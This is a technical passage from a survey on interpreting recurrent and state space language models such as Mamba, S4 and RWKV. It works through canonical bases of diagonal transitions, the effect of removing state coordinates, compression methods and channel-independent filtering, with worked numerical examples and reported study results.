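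For example, take the earlier memory with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, whose coordinates feed into each other after the 53-degree rotation. Suppose the write and read vectors are both (1, 1), and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. If Q⁻¹ is that rotation, both vectors become (−0.2, 1.4).

| Step | State, original axes | State, rotated axes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 2 |
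| 2 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.14, 1.02) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.25) | (0.286, 0.798) | 1.06 |

The decays do not depend on the description. From the third step on, each output is 1.4 times the previous output minus 0.45 times the one before that. The decays sum to 1.4 and multiply to 0.45, so we could work out both from the outputs alone.

### Distinct decays and repeated decays

Suppose D is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries λᵢ, and a change of basis Q turns it into another diagonal matrix D′ = Q⁻¹DQ with diagonal entries μⱼ. Then DQ = QD′. The entry in row i and column j is λᵢqᵢⱼ on the left and qᵢⱼμⱼ on the right, so qᵢⱼ must be zero unless λᵢ = μⱼ.

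If all the λᵢ are different, each μⱼ can equal only one of them, so each column of Q has at most one nonzero entry. Because Q is invertible, every column has exactly one, and no two are in the same row. Q can therefore only reorder and rescale the coordinates. This makes the diagonal basis *canonical*, meaning that the system determines it up to order and scale.

If several decays are equal, Q can mix their coordinates in any way that keeps it invertible. With decays of 0.9 and 0.9, the transition is 0.9 times the identity matrix, and Q⁻¹(0.9I)Q = 0.9I for every invertible Q. In the example, the rotated state goes from (−0.2, 1.4) to (−0.18, 1.26), and each coordinate still shrinks independently of the other. The outputs are 2, 1.8 and 1.62 on either set of axes, and nothing in the recurrence distinguishes the original axes.

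Nearly equal decays fix the axes only weakly. Rotating two coordinates by an angle φ creates off-diagonal entries of size (λ₁ − λ₂) sin φ cos φ. For the 53-degree rotation, this is 0.192 when the decays are 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.0048 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. In the second case, dropping the off-diagonal entries would leave the model's behavior almost the same over short spans.

If a recurrent layer's transition matrix is diagonal with distinct entries, its canonical basis lies on the native axes, where researchers usually look first. A layer with a full transition matrix also has a canonical basis if the matrix's eigenvalues (the diagonal entries after the change of basis) are all different, but each canonical coordinate is then a combination of native ones.

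### One basis for every input

In many newer models, the transition matrix changes with the input, and a basis that diagonalizes one transition may not diagonalize the next. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) considers all the transitions a model could apply, at any step and on any input. One fixed basis diagonalizes all of them exactly when each is diagonalizable and every two commute (AA′ = A′A).

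Matrices that are diagonal in the same basis commute because they scale each coordinate in that basis separately. For the converse, suppose A scales a vector v by λ. If A′ commutes with A, then A(A′v) = A′(Av) = λA′v, so A also scales A′v by λ. If v is the only direction that A scales by λ, then A′v must be a multiple of v, so A′ scales v as well. If several directions share the factor λ, A′ maps their span into itself, and we can choose directions within the span that A′ scales.

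Rochau uses this classical result about matrices to classify existing architectures. It establishes when a common diagonal basis exists, but not whether that basis is unique. The entry-by-entry argument above settles uniqueness by showing that we can mix two coordinates of the common basis exactly when their decays are equal on every input.

Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the mLSTM layers of xLSTM meet Rochau's condition with real numbers. Mamba-3 and several earlier models meet it with complex numbers. The classification doesn't cover LSTMs and GRUs because their gates depend on the previous state.

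Some models have a fixed transition matrix that still cannot be made diagonal by a change of basis. In one part of H3, an earlier language model, each step moves every stored value one place along and drops the last. Without new input, the state is empty after enough steps, so every entry of an equivalent diagonal matrix would have to be zero. But that matrix would erase the whole state in one step instead of gradually.

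No single basis makes all of DeltaNet's transitions diagonal, because they do not commute. Each transition is I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector, called the key, computed from the current token. It removes a fraction β of the state's component along k. Suppose β is 1, the state is (1, 0), and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Erasing along the first key leaves (0, 0), and erasing along the second then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the state becomes (0.64, −0.48) and then (0, −0.48). Two such updates commute only if their keys are parallel or at right angles, which DeltaNet does not require. Gated DeltaNet adds a shared decay, but its updates still do not commute.

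RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, subtracts a similar term from a diagonal matrix, so its transition is generally not diagonal either, and its coordinates do not evolve independently. DeltaNet's recurrence favours no axes, because applying a rotation R to its state turns the transition into I − β(Rk)(Rk)ᵀ, which has the same form with a rotated key. RWKV-7's native axes remain special, however, because a rotation usually turns the diagonal part into a full matrix, which changes the layer's form.

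### Coordinates that depend on earlier inputs

The basis in Rochau's theorem has to be the same at every step. If the coordinates could change with the input so far, the question would become trivial for any model with invertible transitions. Let Πₜ = Aₜ…A₁A₀ be the product of all transitions up to step t, and define h̃ₜ = Πₜ⁻¹hₜ. Since Πₜ⁻¹Aₜ = Πₜ₋₁⁻¹, the recurrence becomes

h̃ₜ = h̃ₜ₋₁ + Πₜ⁻¹Bₜuₜ

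The new transition is the identity matrix, which is diagonal in every basis. This works even if the original transitions do not commute, so it gives no information about a particular model's axes.

With a single decay of 0.9, this is the step-by-step change of units considered earlier for a simple memory. After 100 steps, the layer would have to multiply each new value by about 38,000 and divide the readout by the same factor. In general, the new write and read matrices depend on the entire input so far, while the original ones may depend only on the current token. A fixed change of basis causes neither problem. The construction also fails if a transition erases part of the state completely, as DeltaNet's does when β is 1.

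### From S4 to Mamba-1

Later models simplified the transition matrix in several steps. The table covers only the recurrence, and its entries hold when decays and angles differ wherever a model allows them to.

| Model | Transition | Changes of state coordinates that keep its diagonal or rotating form |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | Fixed matrix, diagonal plus a low-rank term | Reordering and rescaling of its canonical coordinates, which combine several stored ones |
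| S4D | Fixed complex factor for each coordinate | Reordering and complex rescaling |
| Mamba-1 | Input-dependent real decay for each coordinate | Reordering and rescaling |
| Mamba-2 | One input-dependent decay for the whole head | Any invertible change |
| Mamba-3 | One decay for the whole head, and a rotation for each pair of coordinates | Reordering of pairs, and rotation and rescaling within each pair |

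S4 runs a separate small system for each channel. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) explains that the eigenvalues of the state matrix determine how long the state retains information, and that their magnitudes should be just below 1 for a long memory. The choice of initial state matrix matters a great deal in practice. On a simple classification task, a principled choice gave 80% accuracy, compared with 67% for a random one.

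S4D, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the low-rank term and keeps a complex diagonal matrix. Each step multiplies every coordinate by its own complex number, which shrinks the coordinate and rotates it by a fixed angle. In one version, coordinate n starts with a rate of −½ + iπn. With a step size of 0.01, every coordinate keeps 99.5% of its magnitude at each step, but coordinate 1 takes 200 steps to complete a rotation and coordinate 10 takes 20. The coordinates therefore initially have different frequencies.

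Two models with the same eigenvalues can still train very differently. Gu and colleagues tried a diagonal matrix with the same real eigenvalues as S4's original matrix. The resulting model was 5.45 percentage points less accurate than one of their complex-valued versions on images read pixel by pixel, and 10.17 points less accurate on recordings of spoken words. The diagonal matrix is equivalent to the original only if B and C change to match, and the required values can be extreme.

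For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.89) scales the directions (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), which are almost parallel. The state (0, 1) is 100 times the first direction minus 100 times the second. Individual canonical coordinates can therefore be almost useless, because the information lies in a small difference between two large numbers.

An S4D coordinate takes input from only one channel, with fixed weights, so it can hold only a weighted sum of that channel's past values. Coordinates of the same channel differ only in these weights. S5, a related model, feeds all the channels into one system, so each coordinate can accumulate its own learned combination of them.

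Mamba-1 uses real decays and computes its step sizes, write vector and read vector from the input. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes, each channel has its own step size Δ and its own rates aₙ, while all channels share the write and read vectors. A channel's decays are exp(Δaₙ), and its step size also scales what it writes.

Suppose two coordinates of a channel have rates of −1 and −5. A step size of 0.1 gives decays of about 0.90 and 0.61, while a step size of 1 gives 0.37 and 0.007. The second decay is always the fifth power of the first, so the two do not vary independently. Differing decays are still enough to fix the axes in a recurrence because they act again at every step, whereas scales in a feedforward layer do not fix the axes if their ratio stays the same.

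The shared write and read vectors make the axes harder to change. If we mixed two state coordinates in one channel but not in another, the channels would need different write vectors. Any mixing must therefore be the same in every channel, so two coordinates can mix only if their rates are equal within every channel. Sharing also means that the same entry of the write vector controls what enters coordinate n in every channel, although each channel supplies different content.

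### One decay per head in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all state coordinates in a head have the same decay, so the recurrence does not fix the axes of the state.

If the write and read vectors were fixed, coordinates with the same decay would be redundant. In the example with two decays of 0.9, a single coordinate with a write weight of 1 and a read weight of 2 would give the same outputs of 2, 1.8 and 1.62. Mamba-2 can use 128 such coordinates because its write and read vectors change with the input. A later token can read along the same direction that an earlier token wrote along, much as queries match keys in attention.

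The rest of the layer does fix the axes. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) rotates the state before discarding part of it. The rotation cannot be folded into the matrices that produce the write and read vectors, because two per-coordinate operations follow those matrices. These are a short convolution, which combines each entry with its own values at the last few tokens, and SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The paper therefore applies the rotation at run time, which takes far less computation than updating the state.

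SiLU does not allow the coordinates to be rescaled, since SiLU(2x) is not a fixed multiple of SiLU(x), so they can only be reordered. Mamba-2's state coordinates are therefore more tightly fixed than Mamba-1's, because of the activation function rather than the decay. If a rotation test found Mamba-2's native state axes to be special, the diagonal transition could not explain the result.

Separate decays do not seem essential for good language modelling. According to Lahoti and colleagues, the simplifications from S4 to Mamba-2 largely preserved performance. Rochau's design, HybridMamba, brings back separate decays and adds rotations. HybridMamba models with about 500 million parameters had a lower loss than Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, but a slightly higher loss than Mamba-3. The design changes several things at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of the decays.

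### Rotating pairs in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 keeps one decay per head but also rotates the state coordinates in pairs, by angles computed from the input. Lahoti and colleagues added the rotations because positive real decays cannot track some simple patterns, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A rotating pair can keep track of this by making half a turn for every 1, so that (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0) and then (1, 0) again. On strings longer than those in training, Mamba-3 solved this task perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotations did no better than guessing.

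If the angles vary separately, a change of basis that preserves the form of the recurrence cannot mix pairs. Within a pair, any fixed rotation commutes with the pair's own rotation, so the recurrence fixes each pair's plane but not the axes inside it. We can also treat each pair as one complex coordinate, in which case rescaling by a complex number can include a rotation.

This makes the pair a more natural unit to interpret than either of its coordinates. For example, a pair could count modulo 3 by rotating a third of a turn for each item. The remainders 0, 1 and 2 would correspond to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate is the same for remainders 1 and 2, but the pair is different for all three.

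Mamba-3 also changes how the layer produces its write and read vectors. It replaces the convolution and the activation function that followed it with an RMS normalisation of each vector, followed by a learned bias for each head and coordinate. Removing the convolution apparently does not hurt performance. In a 440-million-parameter model, perplexity was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it.

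The normalisation allows rotations but not stretches. A learned gain for each coordinate would also rule out rotations within a pair if the pair's two gains differed, as happens when a model normalises queries and keys before RoPE. The bias doesn't fix any axes, because a rotated bias is just another vector the model could learn.

The bias could still make training favour particular axes. Its entries all start at 1, and Lahoti and colleagues found that other starting values worked about as well as long as they were positive. Whether a vector's entries are all positive depends on the axes. For example, the 53-degree rotation turns (1, 1) into (−0.2, 1.4). As in other models, Adam could favour the native axes too.

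Inspecting a Mamba-3 state also requires knowing which coordinates the software stores. The efficient implementation adds up the angles so far and applies the total rotation to the write and read vectors instead of rotating the state. Rochau points out that this amounts to using coordinates that depend on earlier inputs. If a pair makes a quarter turn at each step and does not decay, a memory of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (−1, 0) in fixed coordinates, but the stored numbers remain (1, 0). The pair's length is the same in both coordinate systems.

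### Time constants and concepts

By construction, each canonical state coordinate corresponds to a rate of forgetting, a frequency or both. A decay of λ gives a time constant of 1/|ln λ| steps, which is about 9.5 for a decay of 0.9 and 1.4 for a decay of 0.5. In Mamba-1, the time constant changes with the step size, but each coordinate's rate of forgetting relative to the others in its channel stays the same. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) shows that a rotating pair in Mamba-3 behaves like a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum that gradually loses energy. The decay determines how quickly the swings die out, and the angle determines their frequency.

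These properties do not determine what information the coordinate stores. Rochau's condition restricts only the transitions, not what a model writes or reads. A model may also need to store many concepts for the same length of time. For example, an open quotation and an open bracket might both matter for about 20 tokens.

Suppose again that a measures how French a text is and b measures how much it is about dogs. A layer could write a + b to a coordinate with a decay of 0.9 and a − b to one with a decay of 0.5. Both coordinates are canonical, but neither represents a single concept. Rotating the axes to separate the concepts would make each new coordinate depend on the other's previous value at every step.

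When the decays differ, mixing the concepts causes interference if the layer uses them later. At first, half the sum of the two coordinates equals a. One step later it equals 0.7a + 0.2b, so the measure of French now partly reflects dogs. If both decays were 0.9, it would equal 0.9a. With different decays, there is therefore some advantage to storing separately remembered features on separate coordinates, as there may be with separate forget gates in an LSTM. The advantage is smaller if the layer uses the features immediately or if the decays are similar. With decays of 0.9 and 0.89, the result after one step would be 0.895a + 0.005b.

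Even when a state has a clear role, that role may come from how the input controls the recurrence. Liang and Song trained Mamba-3 to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. It reached a scaled accuracy of 100% with angles computed from the input and 4% with fixed angles. A pair of coordinates that rotates half a turn at every step only counts steps. It tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even only if the layer rotates it at 1s and does not rotate it at 0s.

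## What single state coordinates do in trained Mamba models

Mamba-1's recurrence fixes the axes of its state and Mamba-2's leaves them free, but we can't infer from this what a trained model stores on a given coordinate. No published study seems to have matched single state coordinates in a trained Mamba language model to recognisable concepts. Researchers have mostly measured how much the output changes when a coordinate is removed (importance) and whether the coordinate matters more for some texts than for others (specialisation). A coordinate can be both important and specialised without having a meaning that anyone could describe.

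### Splitting a channel's output exactly

In the released Mamba-1 models, each channel's state has 16 coordinates. Let hᵢ(t) be the value of coordinate i at step t, cᵢ(t) the corresponding entry in the read vector, and g(t) the channel's output gate. Coordinate i adds mᵢ(t) = g(t)cᵢ(t)hᵢ(t) to the channel's output, which is the sum of these contributions plus a term that bypasses the state.

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) uses this sum to calculate the effect of removing any set of coordinates from a layer. The output splits into a sum in every basis, but in the basis where the recurrence is diagonal, no coordinate affects another's later values, so leaving a coordinate's contribution out of the output is the same as deleting that coordinate from memory.

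Suppose three coordinates contribute (3, 1, −1) at one step and (2, −1, 1) at the next, so the outputs are 3 and 2. Deleting only the second coordinate changes the outputs to 2 and 3, a total squared error of 2. Deleting only the third also gives an error of 2. Deleting both gives no error, because their contributions cancel at each step.

To handle such cases, let Gᵢⱼ be the sum of mᵢ(t)mⱼ(t) over all steps. The squared error from deleting a set of coordinates is the sum of Gᵢⱼ over every i and j in the set. In the example, G₂₂ and G₃₃ are both 2, and G₂₃ and G₃₂ are −2, so the squared error from deleting coordinates 2 and 3 together is 0. For 16 coordinates, 136 such numbers are enough to compute the error for all 65,536 subsets.

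In 4,464 tests across five models, the calculated errors typically matched those in the running layer to about one part in a million. The calculation covers only the layer's own output. Errors there also change the inputs to later layers, so Bhattacharya measured the effect on perplexity separately.

### Importance changes with the text

Coordinates differ greatly in importance. When Bhattacharya kept only the half of the coordinates with the largest average contributions, the perplexity of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model rose from 12.4 to 14.2. Keeping a random half instead raised it to 127.

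Which half of the coordinates is best also depends on the text. Bhattacharya compared a fixed set, chosen on separate text, with one chosen for each window of 1,024 tokens. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing by window reduced the error to between 44% and 57% of the fixed set's. The models included Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. In the final layers of the smaller Mamba-1 models, the fixed set did about as well.

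Choosing coordinates by window has an unfair advantage because it uses the same tokens for choosing and scoring. When Bhattacharya chose coordinates on the first half of a window and tested them on the second, they produced only 25% of the perplexity gain in the 130-million-parameter model and 18% in a larger one.

The chosen sets also overlap heavily. Bhattacharya's overlap scores for the smaller model imply that two halves of the same window typically share about 7.0 of their top 8 coordinates, and that windows from different domains (prose, code or technical text) share about 6.6. The few coordinates that differ can still greatly affect the error. The coordinates with the longest memory moved in and out of the top half most often, and they also tended to contribute most.

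Bhattacharya held the write vector, the read vector and the step size, each in turn, at its average over the whole collection of texts to find out which of them causes these changes. The table gives the error from choosing by window as a fraction of the fixed set's error, so a value of 1 means choosing by window has no advantage. The Mamba-1 column is the median over the most affected band of layers, and the Mamba-2 columns are medians over all layers.

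| Held at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write vector | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read vector | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The write vector accounts for most of the effect. The step size has little influence because it scales a channel's writes to all coordinates by the same factor. It can affect coordinates differently only through their decays, and in Mamba-2 all coordinates within a head have the same decay.

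### Why importance does not give a coordinate a role

Suppose one coordinate dominates a layer's output in code and another dominates in prose. The first coordinate might detect something about code, or the layer might store the latest noun on the first coordinate in code and on the second in prose. Either would produce the same pattern of importance, but the first coordinate has a stable meaning only if it detects something about code.

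A coordinate's meaning can stay fixed even when its importance changes. For example, a coordinate that tracked open quotation marks would matter only in texts that contain them. To determine whether a coordinate's meaning is fixed, researchers would need to examine what the layer writes to it, as well as how much the coordinate contributes.

Bhattacharya's results count against simple labels such as "code coordinate". A linear classifier identified a text's domain from the sizes of a layer's contributions with 99.7% average accuracy, so the overall pattern depends on the domain. But keeping a fixed set of coordinates for each domain achieved only 2% to 6% of the gain from choosing them for each window. The important coordinates changed within a few hundred tokens, even when the domain stayed the same.

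### Removing coordinates or directions from Mamba-2

A Mamba-2 head has 128 state coordinates, each holding one value for every channel in the head. Because the recurrence keeps its form in any basis, engineers can shrink the state by deleting some coordinates in either the native basis or a rotated one. Comparing the two approaches tests whether the native axes are good units for compression.

Both approaches use two ideas from control theory. *Controllability* is how strongly the inputs drive a part of the state, and *observability* is how strongly that part affects the output. A part is worth keeping only if it has both, because a coordinate that the layer never fills or never reads contributes nothing to the output.

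*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) scores each native coordinate by multiplying its squared value by its squared read weight and averaging over sample text, then deletes the coordinates with the lowest scores. The trained weights alone would be a poor guide to which coordinates to delete, because across the 6,144 coordinates of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, those with larger write and read weights were not generally more active.

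Scoring coordinates one at a time ignores how they combine. Suppose the read vector is always (1, 1) and the state is (10, −9). The coordinates score 100 and 81, so both look important, but they nearly cancel and the output is only 1. Keeping only the first coordinate would change the output to 10, while keeping only the state's component along (0.71, 0.71) would leave it at 1.

Shang and colleagues' method, BASS, looks for such directions. It measures how entries vary together within the write vector and within the read vector, and keeps the directions that are strong in both.

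The output seems to depend on more than a few native coordinates. Four coordinates chosen at random from the 128 typically kept about 3% of the output's energy (its squared size), roughly their share by number, and never kept more than 8.5%. If a few coordinates carried nearly all the energy, a typical random choice would miss them and keep almost none.

In the 130-million-parameter model, the best 32 directions kept 96.6% of a combined measure of controllability and observability, compared with 70.0% for the best ranking of native coordinates. BASS picks its directions to maximise this measure, so they were certain to score higher, but the size of the gap was not guaranteed.

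The effect on predictions is a fairer comparison. The table shows the average rise in perplexity across five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The coordinate control scores native coordinates much as GHOST does, but is otherwise the same as BASS with an equal budget for every layer.

| Method | What it removes | Rise with half the state kept | Rise with a quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
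| GHOST | Coordinates | 1.6 | 111 |
| Coordinate control | Coordinates | 1.5 | 19.2 |
| BASS, equal budget per layer | Directions | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| BASS, budget varied by layer | Directions | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The basis explains only part of the difference between 0.3 and 1.6. The best version of BASS keeps more directions in the layers that need them, while GHOST removes the same share from every layer. GHOST also uses shorter sample texts and prunes one layer at a time, so its scores for later layers reflect the earlier deletions. The coordinate control removes most of these differences. The degradation from halving the state is 1.5 with this control and 0.8 with rotation, a difference of roughly half the total gap.

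Rotation helped much less with recall. Shang and colleagues planted a five-digit number in a text and tested whether the models could repeat it. With half the state, the models kept 67% of their original accuracy under GHOST and 69% under BASS with equal budgets. Varying the budget by layer raised this to 97%, because recall depends mostly on a few layers.

BASS's directions are not obviously more likely to be meaningful than single coordinates. When Shang and colleagues recalculated them from different sample texts, some turned by as much as 90 degrees. The 64-dimensional space they span was more stable, with an overlap of 76% to 91%, compared with 50% for random spaces of that size. The method therefore identifies a useful subspace of the state, but not particular axes within it.

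### Random coordinates and random directions

BASS shows that some directions are better than the native axes. The random-rotation control addresses a separate question, whether the native axes are better than arbitrary ones. Shang and colleagues came close to running this control by testing both random coordinates and random directions as baselines for compression. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they kept 64 random coordinates or 64 random directions.

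| Model | 64 random coordinates | 64 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 130M | 56% | 79% |
| 370M | 57% | 135% |
| 780M | 77% | about 140,000% |
| 1.3B | 48% | 31% |

Random directions did more damage than the native axes in three of the four models, which suggests that the native axes are somewhat special. But the opposite held in the largest model, and the extreme result for the 780-million-parameter model suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on which random directions are drawn. A reliable comparison would need many random draws for each model.

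The geometry of the state gives similar evidence. The best 64 native coordinates capture 69% to 72% of the 64-dimensional space that BASS keeps. They would capture 100% if that space lay exactly on native axes, and about 55% if its orientation were random. The useful directions are therefore closer to the native axes than chance, but still well away from them. The recurrence cannot explain this partial alignment, but the optimiser or the activation function applied to the write and read vectors might.

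### States that barely change direction

In the same Mamba-2 models, a single direction typically carries 87% to 93% of the energy in a head's state. All 128 coordinates then hold nearly the same pattern of values across the head's channels, at different strengths. This direction lies close to the average write vector, so the largest part of the state behaves like a running average of the text. A search for the texts that most strongly activate one coordinate might mainly find texts that raise this average.

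Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report something similar for a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model. The final states after sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, or an angle of less than one degree. A small classifier trained on these states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences.

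However, nearly parallel states can still contain different information. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them. In Wagh and Singh's own tests, a classifier trained on the same kind of state identified the sentiment of sentences with 79% accuracy. They averaged each channel's 16 state coordinates before all of these tests, so none of them measured single coordinates.

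Probes on the complete state can recover more specific content. In *Beyond State Capacity*, two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were asked for one person's profession and then read a list of names and professions. Linear probes could recover that profession from the state after the model had read several more entries. The probes were more accurate, and worked from earlier layers, when a marker in the list flagged the relevant entry. But a linear probe can adjust to any rotation of the state, so its success does not show whether the information lies on one coordinate or many.

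### Reading the state through the vocabulary

A state whose coordinates look meaningless may still have a clear structure in terms of the model's vocabulary. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified Mamba model, without gates, decay or activation functions, to remember pairs of symbols. For example, after reading "A 6 B 3 C 7", it should answer 3 when B appears again.

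The model stores each key-value pair by multiplying a value vector by a key vector and adding the result to its state. Suppose key A is (0.6, 0.8), key B is (−0.8, 0.6), and their values are the plain numbers 3 and 5. The state is 3(0.6, 0.8) + 5(−0.8, 0.6) = (−2.2, 5.4). Neither coordinate equals a stored value, but the dot product of the state with A is 3, and with B it is 5.

In the trained model, the state also looked random. Koren and colleagues then multiplied it on one side by the model's map from symbols to read vectors, and on the other by its map from the state to output symbols. The resulting table had a column for each key and a row for each value, and the stored pairs stood out in it.

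The two key directions in the example are at right angles, so the readings are exact. A real state must hold keys from a vocabulary much larger than its number of dimensions, so the stored pairs interfere, as features do in superposition. Koren and colleagues show that for reliable recall, the number of state coordinates times the embedding width must grow in proportion to the number of stored pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

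The simplified model has no operations that fix the axes of the state coordinates, so we would not expect its individual coordinates to have meanings. Full Mamba models do have such operations. Their recall improved with size in much the same way as the simplified model's, but Koren and colleagues demonstrated the projection only on the simplified model. A trained language model might therefore store some information along directions in the vocabulary and some on single coordinates.

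### Looking for concepts in the state

Deleting state coordinates one at a time would not be enough to show what they mean. *Refit the Probe* shows the difficulty in a small Mamba model trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A probe read the answer from a late layer of the residual stream with 0.987 accuracy. After the direction it used was deleted, a newly trained probe reached 0.988, because other directions contained the same information. Duplicated information could hide the role of a state coordinate in the same way.

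The write vector would be a more promising place to start, since Bhattacharya found that it largely determines which coordinates matter. In Mamba-1, all channels share this vector. Researchers could describe the tokens for which one of its entries is large, test the description on new text, and repeat both steps on randomly rotated write vectors.

So far, researchers have looked for concepts along learned directions rather than in single state coordinates. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) fits a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead fits one to the recurrent state. Each learned unit has the same shape as a single update to that state, so it can replace one of the model's own updates.

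Young tested such replacements in one head of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model. At 88% of 2,500 positions, inserting the learned unit kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the update did. Randomly chosen units typically did worse than deletion, so it matters which unit is inserted at each position. But doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, and an attempt to steer the model's writing by editing its state had no effect.

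The autoencoder units with the clearest descriptions come from a different kind of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, in a small Qwen3.5 model. One was active on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on parts of newly introduced names. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, fewer than 1% of the units closely matched a unit from another run.

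## Channels in Mamba, Hyena and RWKV

A channel is one coordinate of a layer's inner vector, followed along the whole sequence, so it carries one number per token. In Mamba-1, each channel writes its number into its own memory of 16 state coordinates and reads a single number back. The 130-million-parameter model has 1,536 channels, or 24,576 state coordinates, per layer. The contributions of a channel's state coordinates can cancel one another, and the channel's output already includes any cancellation, so a whole channel may be a better unit to interpret than one of its state coordinates.

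### One filter per channel

Mamba, Hyena and RWKV are language models that mostly combine information across tokens separately in each channel. A linear map produces the channels, the layer filters each one over time, and another linear map mixes the results. This is called *channel-independent mixing*. It ties the computation to particular axes only when the channels have different filters.

A filter is a list of weights for the current token, the previous token and so on. The filter (1, 0.5) adds half of the previous value to the current one. Suppose two channels receive (1, 2) at the first step and (0, 0) at the second. The table shows their outputs with and without the earlier 53-degree rotation, which the next layer undoes after the filtering.

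| Filters | Rotated before filtering? | Output at step 1 | Output at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) in both channels | No | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| (1, 0.5) in both channels | Yes | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.1) | No | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.1) | Yes | (1, 2) | (−0.14, 0.52) |

If the filters are identical, rotating before filtering gives the same result as rotating afterwards, so no choice of axes is privileged. Undoing the rotation after filtering gives the wrong second output when the filters differ. No other correction works, because both filters start with 1, so only the exact inverse rotation restores the first output for every input.

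Let fᵢ(k) be channel i's weight for the token k steps back. A change of coordinates Q needs a matrix P such that fᵢ(k)qᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼfⱼ(k) for every k, so Q can mix two channels only if one filter is a constant multiple of the other. The filters (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) meet this condition because the second is twice the first, and the next layer's weights can absorb the factor of 2. If no filter is a multiple of another, Q can only reorder and rescale the channels. The same holds for filters that change with the input, except that the ratio between two filters must stay the same on every input.

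### Inside a Mamba-1 block

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the first version of the architecture, Mamba-1. In each block, one linear map turns the residual stream into channels and another produces the inputs to the output gates. Each channel passes through a short convolution and a SiLU activation. Further linear maps compute the step sizes, the write vector and the read vector from all the channels. The recurrence then runs in each channel, the output gate multiplies the result, and a last linear map returns the product to the residual stream.

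The table takes each step alone, as if nothing else in the block distinguished the channels.

| Step | What differs between channels | Changes of channel coordinates it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Weights on the last few tokens | Reordering and rescaling, if no filter is a multiple of another |
| SiLU | Nothing, but it acts on each value separately | Reordering |
| Step size | How fast the channel forgets and how strongly it writes | Reordering and rescaling, if every channel's step size differs |
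| Decay rates | The rates of the 16 state coordinates | Reordering and rescaling, if every channel's rates differ |
| Write and read vectors | Nothing | Any invertible change |
| Output gate | The number that multiplies the channel's output | Reordering and rescaling, if the gates vary independently |

SiLU alone limits the allowed changes of basis to reordering the channels, so the other operations cannot restrict a complete Mamba-1 block any further. They matter when designers remove SiLU. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) retrained Mamba without the SiLU after the convolution and reported the same task performance. In that version, the remaining operations still fix the channels but not their scale.

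Mamba also adds a fixed multiple of each channel's input to the recurrence's output. Neighbouring weights could absorb a fixed scaling of the whole channel, but this addition changes only the channel's weight on the current token, so different multiples give the channels different filters even if their recurrences are identical.

Each channel stores its own state, but the step sizes and the write and read vectors depend on every channel, so a change in one channel can alter how another forgets. When a Mamba-1 layer is split across several GPUs, each GPU can run its own share of the channels, but the GPUs must first exchange data to compute the step sizes and vectors (Dao and Gu, 2024, *Transformers are SSMs*). Mamba-2 avoids this exchange by computing them directly from the block's input.

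### Step sizes as gates

The step size acts much like a gate in an LSTM or GRU. Gu and Dao prove that with one state coordinate per channel, a decay rate of −1 and a constant write weight of 1, the recurrence becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where g is a sigmoid gate computed from the input. The fraction of memory kept, 1 − g, equals exp(−Δ), where Δ is the step size. A step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the memory and gives the current token little weight, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5% and replaces the rest with the current input.

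Gu and Dao first considered a single input-dependent signal for all channels, reasoning that every channel should ignore an irrelevant token. They then generalised it to a small set of signals, which each channel combines with its own weights. The channels' step sizes therefore cannot vary completely independently, but even a few shared signals can give two channels different filters.

The channels also start training with different memory lengths. The usual initial step sizes lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and the slowest state coordinate has a rate of −1, so its time constant ranges from 1,000 tokens in some channels to 10 in others. A long memory in a trained channel may therefore be left over from initialization.

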